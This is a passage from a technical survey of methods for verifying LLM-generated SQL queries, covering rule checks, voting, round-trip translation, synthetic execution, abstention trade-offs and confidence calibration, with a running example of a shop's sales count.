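PV-SQL uses ten rules that connect words in the question to parts of the query. "How many" requires a count, "unique" requires `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`, and "top 3" requires sorting and a limit. If the query breaks a rule, the model gets a message explaining the problem and tries again, up to five times.

Tian and Zhang report that BIRD's reference queries satisfied these rules 99.39% of the time. The rules therefore rarely reject a query that the benchmark accepts, but this figure doesn't show how many wrong queries pass. The shop's question triggers the "how many" rule. The query with fan-out, the query that loses the last day and the query that includes the test order all contain `COUNT`, so all three pass.

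The rules still helped. Without checking and repair, GPT-4o got 61.8% of BIRD questions right, compared with 65.1% for the full system. When a language model did the checking instead of the rules, accuracy was 59.1%, worse than with no checking. A likely reason is that the model changed queries that were already right. Gong and colleagues saw this when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review queries written from a basic prompt. It fixed 22 and broke 21. With SQLens's error reports, it fixed 66 and broke 16.

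SQLens combines all its signals to decide whether a query is wrong. It caught 76% of the wrong queries from DIN-SQL, many of which had filters that matched nothing, but only 45% of those from MAC-SQL or CHESS. The published figures imply that it also flagged roughly 17% to 26% of correct queries, depending on which system wrote them. Asking the model directly whether a query was correct caught 8% of MAC-SQL's errors and 16% of CHESS's.

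Arif and Singh designed a scoring method for systems already in use, where there may be no reference query or access to the schema. A language model receives the user's question, the system's own rewording of it, the query and a list of local rules. It compares the filters that the question implies with those in the query and gives an overall verdict. The score out of 100 is:

score = 10 × (filter points + verdict points) × confidence factor

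A query can get up to 5 points for its filters and up to 5 for the verdict. It gets 5 filter points if it has all the filters the question implies, or 4 if it also has extra ones. The confidence factor is 1, 0.8 or 0.5.

This can penalise the right query. If the shop excludes test orders, the right query has a filter that isn't in the question. With a favourable verdict and high confidence, it scores 90, while the query that wrongly counts the test order scores 100. The shop can list the filter as harmless, but then both queries score 100, because the list permits the filter without requiring it. Three systems averaged between 82.1 and 91.3, but Arif and Singh don't report how often high-scoring queries were right, so these averages can't be read as accuracy.

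### Agreement among several queries

Another approach is to generate several queries and see whether they agree. *ReToolSQL* generates 16, groups them by result and returns a query from the largest group. The idea is that right queries give the same result, while wrong ones tend to differ from one another. Comparing results exactly can put two queries in different groups just because their columns are in a different order, so *SIRIUS-SQL* also gives credit for individual cells that match.

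Voting removes occasional mistakes but keeps those that most of the queries share. If 12 of 16 queries count the shop's test order, the vote selects 4 sales instead of 3. All the failures that Zhu and Choi sorted by cause, including those with missing filters, came from questions where the majority answer differed from the reference.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers a question only if enough of a model's queries agree. The model wrote 50 queries for each of 508 questions from a variant of Spider. The agreement threshold was meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions, counting unanswered questions as not wrong.

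The method met its statistical guarantee according to the benchmark's labels, with wrong answers on about 9.9% of questions for each of two models. Two SQL experts judged the answers wrong on 20.0% and 17.2% of questions. Stricter labels, which required agreement with the reference query on several databases, were also unreliable. The experts rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed this test and accepted most of those that failed it. A statistical guarantee about wrong answers therefore depends on how answers are judged to be wrong.

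### Google's test of three verifiers

Alrashed and colleagues compared three verifiers, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simplest, direct critique, the model receives the question, the schema and the query, and decides whether the query is correct.

In round-trip translation, the model first turns the query back into a question without seeing the original question. In a separate call, it rates how closely the two questions match, from 1 to 5, and the verifier accepts a 4 or 5. The model might turn the shop's fan-out query into "How many order lines belong to orders placed in February?", which should get a low rating.

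Synthetic execution tests the query on invented data. In its best version, the model invents a plausible answer to the question and then a small database in which that answer is correct. The verifier runs the query on that database and accepts it only if the result matches the invented answer. For example, the model might choose an answer of 2 sales and invent two February orders, one of which has two order lines. The fan-out query returns 3, so the verifier rejects it. If both orders had a single line, the same faulty query would return 2 and pass.

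The test questions came from BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA. A text-to-SQL system wrote a query for each question, and Alrashed and colleagues labelled it right if its result matched the reference query's. This gave them realistic wrong queries to test. They also used the reference queries themselves as examples of right ones. These are the results for the best version of each verifier, and for combinations that accept a query only if every verifier does:

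| Verifier | Wrong queries accepted | Right queries rejected | Model calls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 1 | 8 seconds |
| Round-trip translation | 65.8% | 15.8% | 2 | 41 seconds |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 2 | 51 seconds |
| Round-trip and synthetic | 40.2% | 30.5% | 4 | over 90 seconds |
| All three | 36.4% | 32.6% | 5 | about 100 seconds |

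The study's abstract highlights that the verifiers caught 64% of errors. That figure comes from the last row, where they also rejected about a third of the correct queries. Accepting a query if any one verifier accepts it would instead reject only 1.2% of correct queries but let through 91.4% of wrong ones.

Combining verifiers helps most when they miss different errors. If round-trip translation and synthetic execution made independent mistakes, 39% of wrong queries would pass both, close to the measured 40.2%. For direct critique and round-trip translation, the same calculation gives 51%, but the measured figure is 60.3%. These two methods tend to miss the same errors, perhaps because both read the query's text. Synthetic execution provides different evidence because it runs the query.

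Alrashed and colleagues examined ten wrong queries that had passed both the round-trip and synthetic checks. The main problems were missing columns, such as a query that checked lap times without returning them, and filters that were too broad, such as one that used `OR` instead of `AND`. Ten queries are too few to show how common each problem is.

They also examined ten correct queries that the two checks had rejected. Some used an unusual method, and others added clean-up steps that the question didn't mention, such as ignoring empty values. The shop's correct query likewise excludes a test account that the user never mentioned. A round-trip check could therefore rank the query that includes this account higher.

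### How wrong labels distort these rates

The measured rates depend on labels that are sometimes wrong, and each kind of faulty label distorts them differently:

| Case | Label | If the verifier accepts | If the verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right query differs from a faulty reference | wrong | counts as a false acceptance | counts as a correct rejection |
| The reference query itself is faulty | right | counts as a correct acceptance | counts as a false rejection |
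| A wrong query matches by coincidence | right | counts as a correct acceptance | counts as a false rejection |

Alrashed and colleagues used their hand-checked sample of rejected reference queries to revise their estimates of synthetic execution's error rates. The false rejection rate fell from 16.9% to about 4.2% (99% confidence interval 1.8% to 8.6%), and the false acceptance rate fell from 59.5% to about 41.2% (32.5% to 49.8%).

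The estimate for false acceptances is less certain, because the sample was used to check the reference queries rather than the generated ones. A generated query can still be wrong when its reference query is faulty. The study gives no corrected rates for the other two verifiers, so it is unclear how the three would compare if all the labels were correct.

### What a user gains when the system declines to answer

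A system can use a verifier to decide when to abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Let w be the share of queries that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then:

share of questions answered = (1 − w)(1 − r) + w × a

share of answers still wrong = w × a / share of questions answered

Suppose 200 of 1,000 queries are wrong, and the system answers only when the round-trip and synthetic checks both accept a query. It answers with 80 of the 200 wrong queries and 556 of the 800 right ones. The user gets 636 answers (64% of the questions), and 12.6% of them are wrong.

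Without the checks, 20% would have been wrong, so each answer is more reliable. But the user loses 244 right answers to avoid 120 wrong ones. The trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good. For a better text-to-SQL system, the same checks become harder to justify:

| Wrong before the checks | Questions answered | Answers still wrong | Right answers lost for each wrong one avoided |
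|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 12.6% | 2.0 |
| 12% | 66% | 7.3% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 68% | 3.0% | 9.7 |

The table assumes that the verifiers' rates stay the same, although a better system's remaining errors may be harder to catch. Alrashed and colleagues tested a system that got 27% of questions wrong. With the two checks, it answered 61.8% of questions, and 17.9% of those answers were wrong. The formula gives almost the same result.

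Abstention looks much better with the corrected rates. If 20% of queries are wrong, a system using synthetic execution alone would answer 85% of questions, and 9.7% of those answers would be wrong. With the uncorrected rates, it would answer 78% of questions, and 15.2% of those answers would be wrong. To know which figures are closer to its own, a company would need to measure a verifier on its own questions, using labels that people have checked.

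When a check rejects a query, the system could ask the user a question or send the query to an analyst instead of returning nothing. If the rejection was a mistake, the user would still get the answer, but later.

### Confidence scores and newer verifiers

A verifier that scores answers lets a company choose how cautious to be. The scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers scored at 80% are correct.

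Richardson compared several scores on queries that GPT-4o-mini had written for the 800 BIRD questions, 45.1% of which matched the reference. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Several queries return the same result | 0.613 |
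| The model's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| Several queries have the same text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the query | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

The two judges, which came from different companies, made different errors, and their combined score was well calibrated, with an average calibration gap of 3 percentage points. But with a threshold meant to keep wrong answers below 30%, the system answered 27% of the questions and still got 24% of those wrong.

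A model's stated confidence in its own work was far less useful. After GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its queries, it gave 99% of them a confidence of at least 90%, but only 46.8% were right. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adjusting a model's internal probabilities worked better than prompting it to check itself.

Developers can also train a verifier on queries labelled right or wrong. Richardson's trained verifiers scored 0.77 to 0.80 on familiar databases but about 0.66 on new ones. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) introduces GradeSQL, which trains a model to score candidate queries and picks the highest-scoring one. GradeSQL chose correct queries moderately more often than majority voting did.

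*TraceSQL*, published in August 2026, scores a query using 67 features of the question and query, such as whether a filter matches the question or whether the query groups its rows. On BIRD databases it hadn't trained on, its AUROC was 0.645, which is higher than a GradeSQL model's 0.583 but much closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1). Developers can see which features led to a low score, which helps them find the fault.

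None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and those models would probably catch more errors. But the models that write the queries are improving too. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.677.

### Rules that a check never sees

No check can reliably detect that a query breaks a rule if the rule doesn't appear in anything the check uses. Suppose two shops have identical tables and data, and both ask a model the same question about last month's sales. Shop A counts test orders as sales and Shop B doesn't, but neither has written its rule down. The model writes the same query for both, and it includes the test order. The query is right for Shop A and wrong for Shop B, but a check would have the same information in both cases.

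A verifier receives identical inputs from the two shops, so it accepts the query with the same probability, p, in both. At Shop A it falsely rejects the query with probability 1 − p, and at Shop B it falsely accepts it with probability p:

false rejection at A + false acceptance at B = (1 − p) + p = 1

A coin toss gives the same total. A more capable verifier can't lower it, because nothing in its inputs distinguishes the shops.

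A language model checking a query can use what it learned in training about how businesses usually work. For example, if an account is named "test account", the model can infer that its orders are probably not sales. This works well for common rules. If 95 of 100 shops exclude test orders, a check that applies this rule to all of them will be right about 95.

In Richardson's results, a judge that saw only the question and the query had an AUROC of 0.692, well above guessing. Adding the schema made almost no difference (0.688), but adding BIRD's notes, which explain terms and values, raised it to 0.724. The judge could infer a good deal without the notes, and they supplied some of what it couldn't infer. A model may also know a common rule and fail to apply it. In Pillai's car dealer test, for instance, a model that had only the schema often left out required filters.

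The reply fails when sensible businesses follow different rules, such as the two ways of assigning a refund to a month. The refund records look the same under either policy. A model also can't assume that the newest policy applies, because a user may ask for a report under an older rule, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A check can catch the wrong choice only if it is given the intended rule, as the conformance tests in the section on metric definitions are.

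### The checks applied to the shop's errors

Suppose the shop excludes refunded and test orders from its sales but hasn't written either rule down. The table shows how each check would handle four wrong queries. "Measured" means a study observed queries with the same kind of error passing the check, and "reasoned" means the entry follows from how the check works.

| Check | Fan-out from `order_lines` | Lost last day | Refunded order counted | Test order counted |
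|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and names | misses (measured) | misses (measured) | misses (reasoned) | misses (measured) |
| SQLens's signal for unneeded tables | catches (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) |
| Looking at stored values | misses (reasoned) | may catch, if the model notices the times of day (reasoned) | shows the refund but not the rule (reasoned) | shows the account but not the rule (reasoned) |
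| Empty or odd result | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) |
| PV-SQL's word rules | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) | misses (reasoned) |
| Round-trip translation | may catch (reasoned) | may catch (reasoned) | misses, unless the model guesses the rule (reasoned) | misses, unless the model guesses the rule (reasoned) |
| Agreement among queries | catches if most queries avoid the join (reasoned) | catches if most queries use the right end date (reasoned) | misses if most queries count it (reasoned) | misses if most queries count it (measured) |
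| Synthetic execution | catches if an invented order has two lines (reasoned) | catches if an invented order falls during the last day (reasoned) | misses, unless the model guesses the rule (reasoned) | misses, unless the model guesses the rule (reasoned) |

The measured entries in the first row come from Jin and Zhu's audit, where reference queries that had fan-out, left out the last day or lacked a default filter all ran without an error. The measured entry for agreement comes from the failures Zhu and Choi reported, where the missing filters were of the same kind as the shop's test-account rule.
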